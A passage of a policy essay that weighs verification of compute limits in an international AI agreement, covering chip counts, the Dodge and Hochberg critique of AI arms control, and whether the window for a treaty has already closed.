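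However, governments may not be willing to act until late. One of Plan A's writers thinks something like the plan becomes more feasible as AI's effects on the world grow, because people will accept larger and less familiar measures. He acknowledges that this might come too late, and he favors working on every route at once to get a deal as soon as possible. The hardest problem for any of these proposals is that the events most likely to persuade a president, such as AI visibly taking over research, would also invalidate Plan A's estimate of a decade.

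Verification tools also take time to build. Harack and colleagues find that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, but cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute. Waiting for the tools before signing looks like a mistake in the central case, since a two-year wait would take up the whole period in which an agreement could be verified.

Signing with crude checks would shorten the window less than waiting for better tools, at least for American inspectors. ChinaTalk's estimate that China has 2.8 million H100e probably describes late 2025, and if China's stock has grown with the world's, it is now about seven million. If crude inspections could not account for the use of a tenth of that, China could add 700,000 H100e of secret work to its 660,000 hidden chips, which would shorten the window by eight months. For a country with five times as much compute, presumably the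 United States, the same tenth would be 3.5 million H100e, and Chinese inspectors would lose about 1.7 years. That is nearly as bad as a year's delay, but it assumes that nobody ever improves the checks. Once the tools worked, the secret use of declared chips would end, while chips that disappeared during a delay would stay missing.

The tools are cheap compared with what they would protect. According to Kokotajlo's interview, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and the tools would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Governments and companies could pay for them now without deciding whether they want a treaty.

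### The case against counting and capping AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call arms control for AI a "category error" in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that has long been skeptical of arms control. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They also argue that neither inspections nor ceilings work on computing time, model weights, engineers or electricity.

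They also expect American companies to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure Chinese companies did not. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance as precedents. They propose instead that the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access for as long as American control of the supply chain's chokepoints lasts. They cite estimates that this control has a half-life of five to ten years. According to a closing note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these arguments, based on a conversation with one of the authors, and the authors edited it.

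The example of the legal brief is a good objection to rules about how people use AI. It is much weaker against a limit on training, because a large run takes thousands of chips for months, whatever its purpose. The critics are right that weights and engineers are hard to count, but chips are easier, and Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires counting them. They want export controls to cover even "the chips already in the wild", and Washington could not enforce that without knowing where those chips are, so if smuggling defeats a treaty, it also defeats their alternative.

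The point about unequal compliance is stronger. A Chinese whistleblower lacks the courts and newspapers an American one could turn to, so the yearly chance of exposure is probably lower in China. But a treaty that let both sides inspect would give Washington more information about Chinese data centers than it has now. When the Soviet Union cheated by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, American satellites found it. The standard is whether the other side would probably catch a serious violation in time. An AI agreement would probably meet that standard in the favorable case and would not meet it in the unfavorable one.

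The half-life matters mostly for long agreements. A control that halves every five years would still have two thirds of its strength at the end of the central window, but only about a sixth after 13 years. Under a joint agreement it might weaken more slowly, because China would monitor its own factories together with the United States.

### The case that the window has already closed

Other skeptics accept the logic of counting but think it is too late for counting to work, or that it never worked. The unfavorable case describes the first objection. If today's largest training runs are enough to produce AI that automates research, the hidden chips that probably already exist could repeat such a run in about a month, and no inspection system could be ready in time. This worry is reasonable now that AI does a growing share of research at the leading companies.

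The reply is that the window closes at different times for different capabilities. An agreement that could no longer keep a hidden project from automating research might still keep it from reaching the capabilities companies would otherwise build in 2030. That second window would last about 3.2 years even if the project had 1.6 million hidden H100e and progress were tenfold a year. The reply is weaker if a project that can automate research uses that ability to speed up its own progress, because the tenfold rate would no longer hold.

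AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that compute, chips and data centers by themselves probably do not show reliably how close a state is to superintelligence. A rival with fewer chips could be ahead because of a better idea. The article responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors that rival states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project close to superintelligence. This deterrence requires each side to know how close the other is.

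Inspectors enforcing a ceiling need to know only whether anyone has exceeded it, and a low ceiling leaves room for error. But drafters who cannot tell how close a rival is also cannot tell how low to set the ceiling. To address this, the MIRI draft sets a limit well below levels developers had already passed, and Plan A has each side watch the other's research.

Neither answer covers a new kind of AI that a small team could train on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would not be robust to one. Their research ban might delay its discovery, but if the idea became public, counting the world's AI chips would do very little to show who was using it.
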